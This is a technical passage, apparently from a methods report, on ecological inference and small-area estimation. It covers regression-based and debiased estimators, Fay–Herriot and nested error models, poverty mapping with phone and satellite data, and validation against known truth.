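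In a 1998 review, reprinted as *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (2009), Freedman, Klein and colleagues tested King's method on data where the truth was known. Its estimates were far from the truth and close to those of Goodman's regression, and its diagnostics did not reliably reveal the failures.

A much cruder method, the neighborhood model, was more accurate on the same data. It assumes that group membership makes no difference within a region. In the review's example, a precinct has 100 Hispanic and 400 other registered voters, and a Hispanic candidate gets 90 votes. The neighborhood model attributes a fifth of those votes, or 18, to Hispanic voters.

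In *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, King (1999) replied that the reviewers had misunderstood or misrepresented earlier work, his approach and their own results. He also complained that they had refused to share their data and software.

Later work favours the critics on the main statistical point. Kuriwaki and McCartan rewrote King's model as a regression and found that it relies on the same assumption as Goodman's. King also offered a version with covariates, and some researchers have had better results with it. But Gnaldi and colleagues note that the improvement depends on which covariates the analyst includes, and that King's diagnostics are of little help in choosing them. These findings don't vindicate the neighborhood model, because it makes an equally strong assumption, that Black and white residents of the same precinct vote alike.

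### Coarsening at random with covariates

Coarsening completely at random is rarely believable. For air pollution, McCartan and Kuriwaki point out, it would mean that poor residents of Los Angeles and of rural Montana breathe equally dirty air on average. The usual remedy is to require it only among regions that are alike in other respects. With $Z_g$ for the region's covariates and $n_g$ for its population, coarsening at random says that

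$$E[B_{gk} \mid Z_g, \bar{x}_g, n_g] = E[B_{gk} \mid Z_g].$$

For phones and electricity, the covariates might be how urban a district is and how far it lies from the grid. Among districts that match on both, phone owners must be no more likely to have electricity where phones are common than where they are rare. This requirement is met if a person's expected outcome depends only on their group and their district's covariates, though that condition is stronger than necessary.

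Combined with the accounting identity, the assumption fixes part of the shape of the regression:

$$E[\bar{Y}_g \mid Z_g, \bar{x}_g] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(Z_g)\,\bar{x}_{gk}.$$

The functions $f_k$ of the covariates can take any form, but the group shares must enter linearly, each multiplied by its own $f_k$. The analyst should therefore include products of the covariates and the group shares in the regression. Adding the covariates only as separate terms would assume that distance from the grid changes the rates of owners and non-owners by the same amount.

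Adding covariates also leaves less variation in the group shares, and some must remain to estimate the groups' averages. McCartan and Kuriwaki call this requirement positivity. Sex is a hard case even without covariates, since nearly every district is about half female. In the extreme case, an analyst could use the group share itself as the covariate. Coarsening at random would then hold automatically, but the regression would have no variation to use. Among the Wallace counties, little variation remained once the analyst compared only those with similar shares of enslaved people in 1860.

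The assumption implies a relationship that is linear in the shares, so a curved relationship is evidence against it. McCartan and Kuriwaki built a test on this, but they caution that it often misses violations and does not measure the size of the resulting bias. A straight line does not prove that the assumption holds, since the averages in the three-region example lie exactly on one.

### The debiased estimator

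Analysts rarely know the form of the functions $f_k$, so McCartan and Kuriwaki estimate them flexibly from many transformations of the covariates, with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. The penalty prevents overfitting but introduces a bias, which a second step corrects.

1. Regress the regional outcomes on the group shares multiplied by the transformed covariates.
2. Use the fitted regression to predict the outcome of each region as if everyone there belonged to group $k$.
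3. Calculate a weight for each region such that the weighted average of the regional outcomes would, by itself, estimate the group's average. Roughly speaking, regions get large weights if the group's share is unusually high for places with their covariates.
4. Apply the weights to the regression's errors, add the result to the predictions, and average over the regions.

For $m$ regions, the estimate is

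$$\hat\beta_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m}\left[\frac{n_{gk}}{\bar{n}_k}\,\hat f_k(Z_g) + \hat\alpha_{gk}\bigl(\bar{Y}_g-\hat{Y}_g\bigr)\right],$$

where $n_{gk}$ is the number of group members in the region, $\bar{n}_k$ the average of that number over regions, $\hat\alpha_{gk}$ the weight and $\hat{Y}_g$ the fitted outcome. The estimator is "doubly robust": in large samples it is correct if either the regression or the weights are correct. It returns an average for each group in the whole population, with a standard error, and still depends on coarsening at random and positivity.

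McCartan and Kuriwaki compared the methods on 1,000 simulated datasets of 500 regions each. They drew the data from King's own model, except that the groups' averages and shares both depended on three covariates.

| Method | Covariates used | Typical error (points) | 95% intervals that contain the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman | No | 5.4 | 31% |
| King | No | 5.1 | 22% |
| Goodman | Yes | 1.4 | 86% |
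| King | Yes | 1.6 | 74% |
| Debiased | Yes | 1.3 | 99% |

Including the covariates cut the error by more than two thirds, while the choice of method barely affected it. The debiased estimator's main advantage was that its intervals accurately reflected the uncertainty. However, the simulation made the problem easier by giving the analyst exactly the right covariates.

In further simulations, the error hardly grew with the number of covariates but rose substantially with the number of groups. This is discouraging for phone data, because even ten yes/no features divide subscribers into 1,024 groups, and phone models use hundreds of features or more. The theory also assumes that the analyst has only the regional average of each feature. In many phone models, individual features are known and only the outcome is regional. McCartan and Kuriwaki mention that guarantees for this case are still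 limited.

### Averages for single regions

Even a perfect estimate of $\beta_1$ would not determine $B_{g1}$ for a particular district. Coarsening at random concerns the expected value of $B_{g1}$ among districts with the same covariates, and each district's own value differs from it. The only evidence about this difference is the district's one equation, which also contains the corresponding difference for $B_{g0}$. If the district's electrification rate is higher than predicted, the rate could be higher than expected among owners, non-owners or both, and data from other districts do not show which.

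King's model uses its bell-shaped distribution to divide the gap between a region's actual and expected outcome among the groups, so its estimates for single regions depend on the choice of distribution. McCartan and Kuriwaki give intervals instead. They assume that, given the covariates, neither the average nor the spread of the $B$s is related to the group shares. They can then estimate the spread and use it to calculate intervals consistent with the accounting identity. More regions improve the estimate of the spread, but the intervals never shrink to a point.

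A test of this method used 1,759 precincts around Miami, where the voter file records each person's race and party. The typical error in a precinct's Republican share was 7.3 points for white registrants and 14 for Asian registrants, a much smaller group. The 95% intervals contained the true share at least 95% of the time for every group. Since the typical error is about 7 points even for a large group's average in a precinct, the method can't be expected to recover individuals' outcomes.

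### Allowing for an unobserved confounder

Analysts can never be sure that they have all the covariates they need. A sensitivity analysis asks how strong a missing one would have to be to change the conclusion. McCartan and Kuriwaki adapted a formula from causal inference for this purpose. If coarsening at random would hold with one more covariate, $U$, then leaving $U$ out causes a bias of at most

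$$|\text{bias}| \le \rho\, S\, C_Y\, C_x.$$

$C_Y^2$ is the share of the remaining variation in regional outcomes that $U$ explains, after accounting for the group shares and the observed covariates. $C_x$ grows with the share of the remaining variation in the group shares that $U$ explains. The scaling factor $S$, which comes from the data, is the typical size of the regression's errors times the typical size of the weights. The correlation $\rho$ is at most 1, and a cautious analyst sets it to 1. The formula multiplies $C_Y$ by $C_x$ because a confounder biases the estimate only if it is related to both the outcomes and the group shares.

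Suppose, using invented figures, that the regression typically misses regional rates by 10 points and the typical weight is 6, so $S = 0.6$. A confounder that explains 10% of the remaining variation in outcomes has $C_Y = \sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$. If it also explains 10% of the remaining variation in shares, $C_x$ is roughly $\sqrt{0.1/0.9} \approx 0.33$. The bias is then at most $0.6 \times 0.32 \times 0.33 \approx 0.06$, or 6 points, which could account for all of a 5-point gap but would matter little for a 50-point gap.

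The analyst can judge how strong a confounder is plausible by leaving out each observed covariate in turn and measuring how strong a confounder it would have been. McCartan and Kuriwaki applied this method to fine-particle pollution in 31,853 US ZIP code areas. They estimated that among people with incomes under $20,000, non-white residents were exposed to 2 micrograms per cubic metre more than white residents. A confounder explaining little more than 3% of the remaining variation on each side could account for the whole gap. A confounder as strong as urbanity or education probably would not reverse the gap's sign, but one as strong as geographic location easily could.

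These benchmarks are only a guide. A missing covariate may be stronger than every covariate in the data.

### Tests against known truth

In a few places, the individual data exist, so researchers can hide them, run the methods on the regional averages and compare the estimates with the true values. The results from the Miami precincts are encouraging. Goodman's regression overestimated Republican registration by 9 points for both white and Hispanic residents and gave negative rates for Black and Asian residents. The debiased estimator, with 16 covariates and indicators for local areas, was off by 2 points for white residents, 0.4 for Hispanic residents and 2.5 for Black residents. Hispanic registrants were much more likely to be Republicans in areas where most Hispanic voters were of Cuban origin (40% against 24%), an important difference between neighbourhoods that was easy to measure.

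Kuriwaki and McCartan's test in North Carolina went less well. The state's voter file lists the race and party of 5.1 million people in 2,465 precincts. The covariates were education, age, income, population density and distance to a large city or university.

| Registered as Democrats | White | Black | Hispanic | White–Black gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 19.5% | 73.8% | 33.2% | 54 points |
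| Goodman | 17.5% | 84.8% | 8.1% | 67 points |
| King | 13.8% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 72 points |
| Debiased, with covariates | 17.6% | 84.2% | 28.7% | 67 points |

All the methods exaggerated the gap between white and Black residents because Black residents were more likely to be Democrats in precincts where they made up more of the population. In an invented example, 20% of white residents are Democrats everywhere, while 65% of Black residents are Democrats in a precinct that is 10% Black and 80% are in one that is 60% Black. The two precincts' overall rates are 24.5% and 56%. A line through these points reaches 81% at an all-Black precinct, which is higher than the true rate for Black residents in either precinct, and 18% at an all-white one, which is lower than the true rate for white residents. Part of the rise in the overall rate comes from the change in Black residents' behaviour, but fitting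 a line attributes all of it to there being more of them.

Adjusting for covariates barely changed the estimated gap. White and Hispanic residents were less often Republican near city centres, so distance to a city was a confounder. But racial composition also varies with that distance, so adjusting for distance left little variation in racial composition. When Kuriwaki and McCartan left out the observed covariates one at a time, each omission biased the estimate by less than 10 points. They correctly concluded that no plausible confounder would erase the gap. Yet the estimated gap was at least 10 points too large, so the unmeasured confounding was as strong as that from any covariate they had measured.

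The Hispanic estimates show the danger of extrapolating beyond the observed data. No precinct was more than 27% Hispanic, and without covariates the estimates ranged from 8% to 86%. King's model produced the 86% estimate with a standard error of about one point, although the true figure was 33%.

Kuriwaki and McCartan's other test concerned ticket splitting, or voting for one party's presidential candidate and the other party's candidate for Congress. They used anonymous records of individual ballots from 63 congressional districts in 2020. Of those who voted for a major-party presidential candidate, 5.2% chose the opposite party for the House of Representatives. All the methods tended to underestimate ticket splitting, typically by 2 or 3 percentage points, which is about half the true rate.

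In part of Wisconsin's 8th district, for example, 16% of Biden voters supported the Republican incumbent, Mike Gallagher. Goodman's regression gave an estimate of 9%. It also implied that 102% of Trump voters supported Gallagher.

Biden voters split their tickets least in precincts where almost everyone voted for Biden, and Trump voters did the same in Trump strongholds. Those precincts lie at the ends of the regression line, where they have the most influence on its slope and where the analyst reads off the estimate. The estimate for all of a party's voters is therefore based on the loyal voters in its strongholds. Covariates can do little about this because the confounder is the party's share of the precinct, and adjusting for that would remove the variation the regression needs.

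A model can predict regional totals accurately and still be wrong about groups within the regions. Gnaldi and colleagues had the age, sex and turnout of 564,405 people eligible to vote in a 2012 party primary in Palermo, Italy, spread over 593 polling stations. Their best regional model, with covariates, predicted the number of voters at each station slightly more accurately than a model fitted to the individual data, but its estimates of turnout by age and sex were much worse for several groups. Where older people voted more than expected and younger people less, the errors cancelled in the total. A phone model that matches the true value for every district could be wrong about its subscribers for the same reason.

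### Assuming only a direction

In both North Carolina and the ticket-splitting data, the estimates overstated the difference between the groups. An analyst who can predict the direction of such an error can use that knowledge without assuming there is no error. *Monotone Ecological Inference* develops this idea.

For a yes/no feature, the gap between the two groups' averages in the whole population is the pooled slope, $(1-\lambda)\,b_W + \lambda\, b_B$, where $b_W$ and $b_B$ are the within-region and between-region slopes and $\lambda$ is again the between-region share of the feature's variation. Goodman's regression, with regions weighted by population, estimates this gap as $b_B$, which is correct if the two slopes are equal. The neighborhood model sets the within-region slope to zero, which gives $\lambda b_B$. Both estimates can be calculated from regional data.

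Now suppose that the difference between groups within a region has the same sign as the tendency of people in the same group to have higher outcomes where the group is more common. *Monotone Ecological Inference* calls this contextual reinforcement. In terms of the slopes, $b_W$ and $b_B - b_W$ have the same sign. The within-region slope then lies between zero and $b_B$, so the true gap lies between the neighborhood model's figure and Goodman's. The analyst does not need to know in advance whether the gap is positive or negative. (The Duncan–Davis bounds may narrow the interval further.)

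The paper's example is the difference in COVID-19 vaccination rates between Republicans and other voters, using data from 3,115 US counties up to the end of 2021. The Duncan–Davis bounds allow a difference from −77.4 to +52.8 percentage points. Goodman's regression gives −47.9 and the neighborhood model −5.5, so under contextual reinforcement the difference lies between these two estimates. This interval is two thirds narrower than the Duncan–Davis bounds and excludes zero, but the difference could still be small or very large.

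There are good reasons to accept the assumption here. If Republicans are warier of vaccines, counties with many Republicans are less likely to require vaccination, and neighbours there are less likely to encourage it, which lowers the rate for everyone. The researchers also matched health records to voter registrations for about 1.3 million people. Republicans were less often vaccinated than Democrats in similar counties, and members of both parties were less often vaccinated where Republicans were more numerous. The sample was not representative, but the method needs only the signs of these two differences, and such a sample is more likely to get the signs right than the exact sizes.

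The assumption can fail, as in the three-region example, where the two signs are opposite and the interval from −1 to −0.73 does not contain the pooled slope of −0.18.

For phone features, an analyst can calculate $\lambda$ from the individual records even when the feature is a number such as texts per day, and the algebra of the slopes is the same. Suppose the analyst assumes contextual reinforcement for texting and electricity. If $\lambda$ is about 0.04, like the clustering of degrees in Adelaide, the pooled slope could be anywhere from 4% to 100% of the slope between districts. The analyst would know the pooled slope's sign but very little about its size.

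## How small-area estimation works

Malawi's statistical office designed its 2019 household survey to measure poverty in each of the country's 32 districts. To find the poorest parts of a district, a ministry would need figures for the next level down, the country's about 420 traditional authorities. *Small Area Estimation with Geospatial Data*, by Merfeld, Chen and colleagues, uses this survey to show why those figures are difficult to produce. Interviewers reached nobody in 121 of the traditional authorities, and 32 households or fewer in half of the others.

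An area's direct estimate uses only the respondents who live there. If half of an area's people are poor, a direct estimate from 32 households chosen at random has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/32} \approx 0.088$, or 8.8 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 33% to 67%, which is too wide to be much use. No fixed number of respondents makes an area "small", according to *Small Area Estimation for Poverty Mapping*, the opening chapter of the World Bank's guidelines on the subject. Each statistical office sets its own limit on how imprecise a published figure may be.

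Although each area has few respondents, the whole survey has thousands. Statisticians can use all of them to estimate how the outcome varies with the census variables, then predict the outcome for each area from its census data, even if the area had no respondents. They call this "borrowing strength" because respondents in one area improve the estimates for others. It works only if the relationship between the outcome and the census variables is similar across areas.

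### The Fay–Herriot model

Fay and Herriot published the best-known model of this kind in 1979, to estimate income per person in US places with fewer than 1,000 people. It is an area-level model, which means that its data consist of one direct estimate and one set of covariates for each area. Let $\theta_g$ be the true average in area $g$ and $\hat\theta_g$ the direct estimate. The model has two equations:

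$$\hat\theta_g = \theta_g + \varepsilon_g, \qquad \theta_g = z_g^{\top} b + u_g.$$

In the model, an area's direct estimate differs from the true value by a sampling error $\varepsilon_g$, whose variance $\psi_g$ is large where there are few respondents. The true value is a regression prediction from the area's covariates $z_g$ plus an area effect $u_g$ with variance $\sigma_u^2$. The area effect covers everything that makes the area different from others with the same covariates.

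This gives two estimates for every area that has respondents. The direct estimate is right on average but noisy. The regression prediction, or "synthetic" estimate, is much steadier but ignores anything peculiar to the area. The Fay–Herriot estimate is a weighted average of the two:

$$\hat\theta_g^{FH} = w_g\,\hat\theta_g + (1-w_g)\,z_g^{\top}\hat b, \qquad w_g = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\psi_g}.$$

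Suppose the area variance is 0.0025, so that a typical area differs from its prediction by 5 percentage points, and that one area has a sampling variance of 0.0075, roughly what 33 independent respondents would give. The weight on the direct estimate is $0.0025/(0.0025+0.0075) = 0.25$. If the direct estimate of the poverty rate is 50% and the model predicts 30%, the combined estimate is $0.25 \times 50 + 0.75 \times 30 = 35\%$.

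If the variances and coefficients are known exactly, the typical error of the combined estimate is $\sqrt{w_g\psi_g}$, or 4.3 points here, compared with 8.7 points for the direct estimate and 5 for the prediction. With ten times as many respondents, the weight on the direct estimate would rise to 0.77 and the combined estimate to 45%. With no respondents, the combined estimate would equal the prediction, 30%.

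The formula treats the sampling variance $\psi_g$ as known, but in practice analysts have to estimate it from the same few respondents. *Area-level Models for Small Area Estimation*, another chapter of the guidelines, describes what happens when none of an area's respondents is poor. The usual calculation then gives a sampling variance of zero, and the formula would give all the weight to the direct estimate, a poverty rate of 0%. Analysts usually drop such areas when fitting the model, then use the model's prediction for them. The estimate of $\sigma_u^2$ can also be zero, and then the direct estimates get no weight in any area, even those with large samples.

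The coefficients $b$ are between-region slopes, since they come from comparing averages across areas. They are the right slopes for estimating area averages, but not for describing individuals.

The US Census Bureau uses the model to estimate poverty and income in counties and states, and the Department of Education uses the results to divide federal funds among school districts. *District-Level Poverty Estimates in Somalia* (World Bank and Somali National Bureau of Statistics, 2025) applies the model to a 2022 household survey.

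### The nested error model

Battese, Harter and Fuller took a different approach in 1988, when they estimated how much land in each of several Iowa counties grew corn and soybeans. They had field data for sampled segments of land and satellite images of whole counties. Instead of modelling the county averages, they modelled the segments:

$$Y_{ig} = x_{ig}^{\top}\beta + u_g + e_{ig}.$$

In poverty mapping, $Y_{ig}$ is usually the logarithm of the spending of household $i$ in area $g$, and $x_{ig}$ contains characteristics such as household size and schooling. All households in an area share the effect $u_g$, which has variance $\sigma_u^2$. The error $e_{ig}$, which has variance $\sigma_e^2$, is specific to each household. Statisticians call this a nested error model because households are grouped into areas and each level has its own error.

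The estimate of an area's effect is the average amount by which its respondents differ from their predictions, reduced by a weight:

$$\hat u_g = w_g\,\bigl(\bar Y_g - \bar x_g^{\top}\hat\beta\bigr), \qquad w_g = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2/r_g}.$$

Here $r_g$ is the number of respondents in the area, and the averages cover only those respondents. *Unit-level Models for Small Area Estimation*, also from the World Bank's guidelines, simulates a population with standard deviations of 0.15 for the area effects and 0.5 for the household errors. With 50 respondents in an area, the weight is $0.0225/(0.0225+0.005) \approx 0.82$. If the respondents' log spending averages 0.11 below the model's predictions, the estimated area effect is −0.09.

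The coefficients $\beta$ are estimated by comparing households, including households in the same area. Two neighbours who differ in both schooling and spending provide evidence about the within-region slope. In the earlier example with three regions, if the outcomes of all six units were known, regressing $Y$ on each unit's $x$ and its regional average would recover the individual slope of 2 and the contextual effect of −3 exactly.

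The analyst has to include the area averages as predictors to separate the within-region slope from the between-region slope. Without them, $\hat\beta$ mixes the two. Poverty mappers often include area averages, but they do so to make the estimates more precise, since the averages explain some of the differences between areas.

### Simulating a census of spending

In *Micro–Level Estimation of Poverty and Inequality*, Elbers, Lanjouw and Lanjouw (2003) proposed a way to use a survey to fill in the spending figures that most developing countries' censuses lack. Analysts have since used this method in more than 60 countries, often with World Bank support. The procedure has five steps.

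1. Find questions that the survey and the census ask in the same way, and check that the answers have similar distributions in both.
2. Fit the nested error model to the survey households, whose spending is known.
3. For every household in the census, calculate the predicted log spending. Add one random draw for the location's effect, which all households there share, and another for the household's own error. Convert the result from logarithms to money.
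4. Count a household as poor if its simulated spending is below the poverty line, and calculate the share of people in each area who live in poor households.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, typically 100 times, and average the poverty rates for each area.

The random draws are essential because households with the same characteristics spend different amounts, so predictions vary less than actual spending does. For example, a household with predicted log spending of 3, or about 20 units of money, is above a poverty line of 12. But with the standard deviations from the guidelines' simulation, it falls below the line in about 16% of rounds. If every household in a country were like this one, applying the poverty line directly to the predictions would give a poverty rate of zero.

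Because every household has a spending figure, analysts can use the same simulated census to estimate average spending, inequality or the depth of poverty. With the Fay–Herriot approach, they need a new model for each of these.

Molina and Rao's empirical best predictor, published in 2010, uses the same model but changes step 3. In that step, Elbers and colleagues draw each location's effect from a distribution centred on zero, even if the survey has respondents there. Over many rounds the draws average out to zero, so the estimate of an area's mean log spending is just the regression prediction. If the respondents in an area are clearly poorer than the regression predicts from their characteristics, the estimate does not reflect this.

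Molina and Rao centre the draw on the estimated area effect $\hat u_g$ instead, and reduce its variance to $\sigma_u^2(1-w_g)$, since the respondents have removed part of the uncertainty. Corral Rodas (2025), in *When Aggregation Misleads*, gives a formula for the resulting probability that a household is poor, which makes simulation unnecessary for poverty rates. With poverty line $L$ and the normal distribution function $\Phi$, it is

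$$P(\text{poor}_{ig}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln L - x_{ig}^{\top}\hat\beta - \hat u_g}{\sqrt{\sigma_u^2(1-w_g)+\sigma_e^2}}\right).$$

For the household with a predicted log spending of 3, an area effect of −0.09 lowers the prediction to 2.91 and raises the probability of poverty from 16% to 20%. Averaging these probabilities over an area's census households gives its poverty rate. In areas without respondents, $\hat u_g$ and $w_g$ are zero, and the two procedures give nearly the same answer.

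Molina and Rao's original method also used the actual spending of surveyed households instead of simulated values, which required finding those households in the census. Statistical offices can rarely do that, so common software omits this step. The loss of accuracy is negligible when the survey covers a few per cent of an area or less. Elbers and colleagues' procedure was the World Bank's default for more than fifteen years, but the guidelines now recommend the empirical best method.

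Both procedures produce a number for every household, but only the area averages are meant to be used. The 20% applies to every household in the area with the same characteristics, and the data don't show which of them are poor.

Neither procedure requires matching survey households to their census records to learn $\beta$. Step 2 needs spending and characteristics for the same households, and the survey contains both because its interviewers also asked the census questions. Phone features are harder to collect because an interviewer cannot see, for example, how many different towers a respondent's calls passed through last year. Someone has to match respondents to their phone records to pair these features with the outcome. Regional truth does not supply such pairs, however accurate it is, so an analyst with only regional truth and phone records cannot carry out step 2.

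### Benchmarking

When a model's estimates for small areas are combined, they often don't match the figure for the country or province that contains them. A national survey average may use thousands of responses, so statistical offices tend to trust it more than the model. They also want to avoid publishing inconsistent tables. Benchmarking adjusts the small-area estimates until their population-weighted average equals the figure for the larger area.

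Suppose a province has two districts, with 60% and 40% of its people. The model puts their poverty rates at 35% and 20%, which implies 29% for the province, but the survey's provincial estimate is 32%. One option is to add the missing 3 points to both districts:

$$\hat\theta_g^{\text{bench}} = \hat\theta_g + \Bigl(\tau - \sum_k \xi_k\hat\theta_k\Bigr),$$

where $\tau$ is the trusted figure and $\xi_k$ is district $k$'s share of the population. The districts then have rates of 38% and 23%. Another is to multiply both rates by 32/29, which gives 38.6% and 22.1%. A third makes the largest changes to the least certain estimates. All three reach 32% for the province, and the provincial figure provides no reason to prefer one to another.

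Benchmarking forces the estimates to agree with the larger figure, so their agreement afterward is not evidence that they are accurate. The size of the adjustment is more informative, because a large one shows that the model is wrong somewhere. But the adjustment can be small even when the model makes large errors, if errors in different districts cancel.

The makers of a phone model could benchmark its scores to regional truth in the same way, for example by adding 3 points to the score of every subscriber in a district. This would correct the district's average without changing how subscribers rank within it. It would also break the sum property of SHAP, because the attributions would still add up to the old score. The extra 3 points come from the district's measured average, not from any feature, so an accurate explanation would list them separately.

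### Literacy in Senegal

*Constructing socio-demographic indicators for National Statistical Institutes using mobile phone data* (Schmid, Bruckschen and colleagues, 2017) was among the first studies to use phone records in place of a census. It estimated the literacy rates of women and men in Senegal's 431 communes. The literacy data came from a 2011 survey in which interviewers tested the reading of 15,688 women and 4,929 men. Of these, 37.8% of the women and 60.0% of the men were literate.

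The survey had respondents in only 242 communes, with a median of 44 women and 14 men in each. These samples provide less information than independent samples of the same size would, because the survey selected clusters of neighbouring households and neighbours tend to have similar schooling. In the Dakar region, this clustering made the variance of women's literacy estimates 6.3 times what independent sampling would have given. At that ratio, 44 women provide about as much information as 7 chosen independently. Direct estimates of men's literacy ranged from 0% in some communes to 100% in others.

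The phone data covered more than nine million numbers and all 1,666 towers of Sonatel, which had about 60% of the market. Confidentiality rules prevented Schmid and colleagues from linking survey respondents to phone numbers, so they could not fit a nested error model with phone features. Instead, they averaged the features over the towers in each commune and fitted a Fay–Herriot model. The roughly 70 features included the number of calls and texts, the average distance between the two ends of a call, and the traffic to Dakar. For 30 communes without a tower, they used a weighted average of the features of nearby towers.

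A selection procedure kept seven features for women and eight for men. Schmid and colleagues modelled a transformed literacy rate, $\arcsin\sqrt{\hat\theta_g}$. The transformation keeps the final estimates between 0% and 100% and makes the sampling variance approximately $1/(4\tilde n_g)$, where $\tilde n_g$ is the number of respondents after allowing for clustering. The features explained 82% of the variation between communes in the transformed rate for women and 76% for men. In communes with respondents, the direct estimate received an average weight of 0.26 for women and 0.21 for men, so the estimates relied mostly on the phone data.

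The unadjusted estimates implied national rates of 36.1% for women and 57.7% for men, slightly below the survey's figures. Schmid and colleagues say they benchmarked the estimates by shifting them all by a constant, but the published estimates fit multiplication better, since the highest commune rate for women rose from 82.2% to 86.1% while the lowest stayed at 0.2%.

They compared phone-based and direct estimates of unemployment, which the census had recorded, by drawing 500 artificial surveys from census data on about a million people. In sampled communes, the median error was 6.8 points for the direct estimates and 4.2 for the phone-based ones.

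The results were useful for assessing the coverage of a women's literacy programme. The programme was running in seven whole regions, including Dakar and Saint-Louis, where estimated female literacy was above average. It left out some communes with very low rates, for instance in the Ziguinchor region.

The study does not show how literate people use their phones. The models for women and men drew on the same pool of features, averaged over all users of a tower, so even the women's model contains no information specific to women's calls. A feature could predict female literacy because it distinguishes towns from villages. Such a feature is enough to find communes that need classes, but it would not justify telling a subscriber that her calling pattern suggests she cannot read.

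### Satellite and phone covariates today

Satellite data have since become more common than phone data in this work, mainly because they are easier to get. Tzavidis, Perfetti Villa and Chasiotis (2026), in *On the use of geospatial data in small area estimation*, point out that many satellite products are free, cover the whole world and are updated often, while mobile network data are hard to obtain. Some projects use both. Flowminder, which analyses mobile phone data for development work, combined them with a survey to map literacy, farm employment and births in health facilities across Nepal, separately for women and men where the indicator allowed it.

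Typical satellite covariates are night-time light, the number of buildings, land cover and rainfall. The analyst averages the pixels over a district, a village or a grid cell. If the survey recorded where each household lives, the analyst can instead average over the area within, say, one kilometre of each home, but the result still describes the household's surroundings rather than the household.

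Where a recent census is available, Tzavidis and colleagues describe adding these averages to the household characteristics in a nested error model to help explain why some areas are poorer. They also describe using the averages in a Fay–Herriot model to replace or supplement census averages, as the phone features did in Senegal. In Mozambique, they had more than 50 satellite layers to choose from. For the UK, they added local figures on benefit claims, house prices and council tax, because satellite variables explained little of the difference between urban and rural incomes.

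The remaining option is a unit-context model, whose outcomes belong to households but whose predictors are all averages for areas:

$$Y_{icg} = z_{cg}^{\top} b + u_g + e_{icg}.$$

Every household $i$ in grid cell $c$ of area $g$ has the same predictors $z_{cg}$. The method therefore needs only a survey, satellite data and population counts for the cells, which makes it attractive between censuses. However, Corral Rodas shows that it can give biased poverty rates. *Small area estimation of non-monetary poverty with geospatial data*, a study of Sri Lanka and Tanzania, uses this method with villages as the cells and benchmarks the results to regional survey figures.

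A unit-context model cannot be used to estimate an individual-level relationship, even though it is fitted to thousands of individual outcomes. The predictors are the same for everyone in a cell, so they cannot account for differences in spending between neighbours, and $b$ reflects only differences between cells. The same limit would apply if researchers linked survey respondents to phone data through the nearest tower instead of through their own phone numbers, because each respondent's measured outcome would be paired with phone features averaged over everyone who used the tower.

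## How small-area estimates are validated

The areas that most need a model's estimates have the least data for checking those estimates. Statisticians therefore rely on several indirect checks, each of which can reveal a different kind of error.

### Comparison with direct estimates

The simplest check is to compare the model's estimate for each area with the direct estimate. This can reveal that the model is generally too high or too low, or that it makes very poor areas look average. But direct estimates contain sampling error. If that error is unrelated to the model's error, the two add up:

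$$E\bigl[(\tilde\theta_g-\hat\theta_g)^2\bigr] = E\bigl[(\tilde\theta_g-\theta_g)^2\bigr] + \psi_g,$$

where $\tilde\theta_g$ is the model's estimate for area $g$, $\hat\theta_g$ the direct estimate, $\theta_g$ the truth and $\psi_g$ the sampling variance. The analyst observes the gap on the left but wants the first term on the right, so the sampling variance has to come off first.

Suppose the direct estimates have a typical sampling error of 8.7 percentage points, as in the earlier Fay–Herriot example. Model A typically differs from them by 10 points and model B by 9.2, so the models look about equally good. Subtracting the sampling variance from each squared difference gives a typical model error of $\sqrt{100-75} = 5$ points for A and $\sqrt{84.6-75} \approx 3$ points for B.

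Sampling noise lowers correlations too. In *Evaluating Alternative Approaches to Small Area Estimation of Poverty*, Dang, Do and colleagues (2026) drew artificial surveys from Mexican and Brazilian censuses. Unusually, these censuses record income from work, so the true poverty rate of every municipality was known. In the paper's 2025 draft, the direct survey estimates for Mexican municipalities had a rank correlation of 0.881 with the true rates, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering from poorest to richest. A model that returned the exact true rate everywhere would therefore score only 0.881 against the survey estimates. One of the tested models scored 0.956 against the true rates, so it ranked municipalities more accurately than the survey estimates that an analyst would normally use to judge it.

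Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez point out in *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning* that most poverty maps made with machine learning and satellite data are validated against direct estimates, even though these can be imprecise for small areas.

Subtracting the sampling variance is not enough if the survey is biased. In one simulation, Dang and colleagues left out every village in the poorest third by household assets, as might happen if interviewers could not reach remote places. The rank correlation between the direct estimates and the truth fell from 0.881 to 0.783, while the best models' correlation with the truth stayed at about 0.95. Comparing a model with these direct estimates would then penalize it for differing from them even where the model was right.

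The subtraction also fails if the model used the same respondents, as a Fay–Herriot estimate does, because the direct and combined estimates then share part of their error. In the Fay–Herriot example, the direct estimate had a weight of 0.25 and the combined estimate had a typical error of 4.3 points. These estimates typically differ by 7.5 points, so subtracting the sampling variance from the squared gap gives $56-75$, which is negative. Adding back $2w_g\psi_g$, where $w_g$ is the weight on the direct estimate, and taking the square root recovers the 4.3 points.

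Edochie, Newhouse and colleagues (2024), in *Small Area Estimation of Poverty in Four West African Countries*, formally tested whether model estimates agreed with direct estimates. They fitted unit-context models to household spending, using satellite averages for one-kilometre grid cells. For each area, they divided the difference between the two estimates by $\sqrt{\text{MSE}_g+\psi_g}$, where $\text{MSE}_g$ is the model's estimated mean squared error and $\psi_g$ is the sampling variance of the direct estimate. They then summed the squares of these values. If the model is right and the errors are unrelated, the total should be close to the number of areas.

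In Burkina Faso, used as a test case, the total was 252 for 234 communes, which is compatible with chance. Guinea (300 for 251 areas) and Niger (272 for 228) failed. However, the denominator does not account for the model's use of the same respondents. With the variances of the Fay–Herriot example, a correct model would produce a total of only about 60% of the number of areas. The test is therefore lenient, so passing it is weaker evidence than failing it.

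### Averaging up to larger areas

Averaging over areas largely cancels their sampling errors, but not a bias they share. If 16 districts each have an independent sampling error of 8.7 points, their average has an error of about 2.2 points. A model that overestimates poverty by 5 points in all 16 would therefore be hard to detect in any single district but easy to detect in the average. This check cannot reveal model errors that cancel, such as an estimate 5 points too high in one district and 5 too low in the next.

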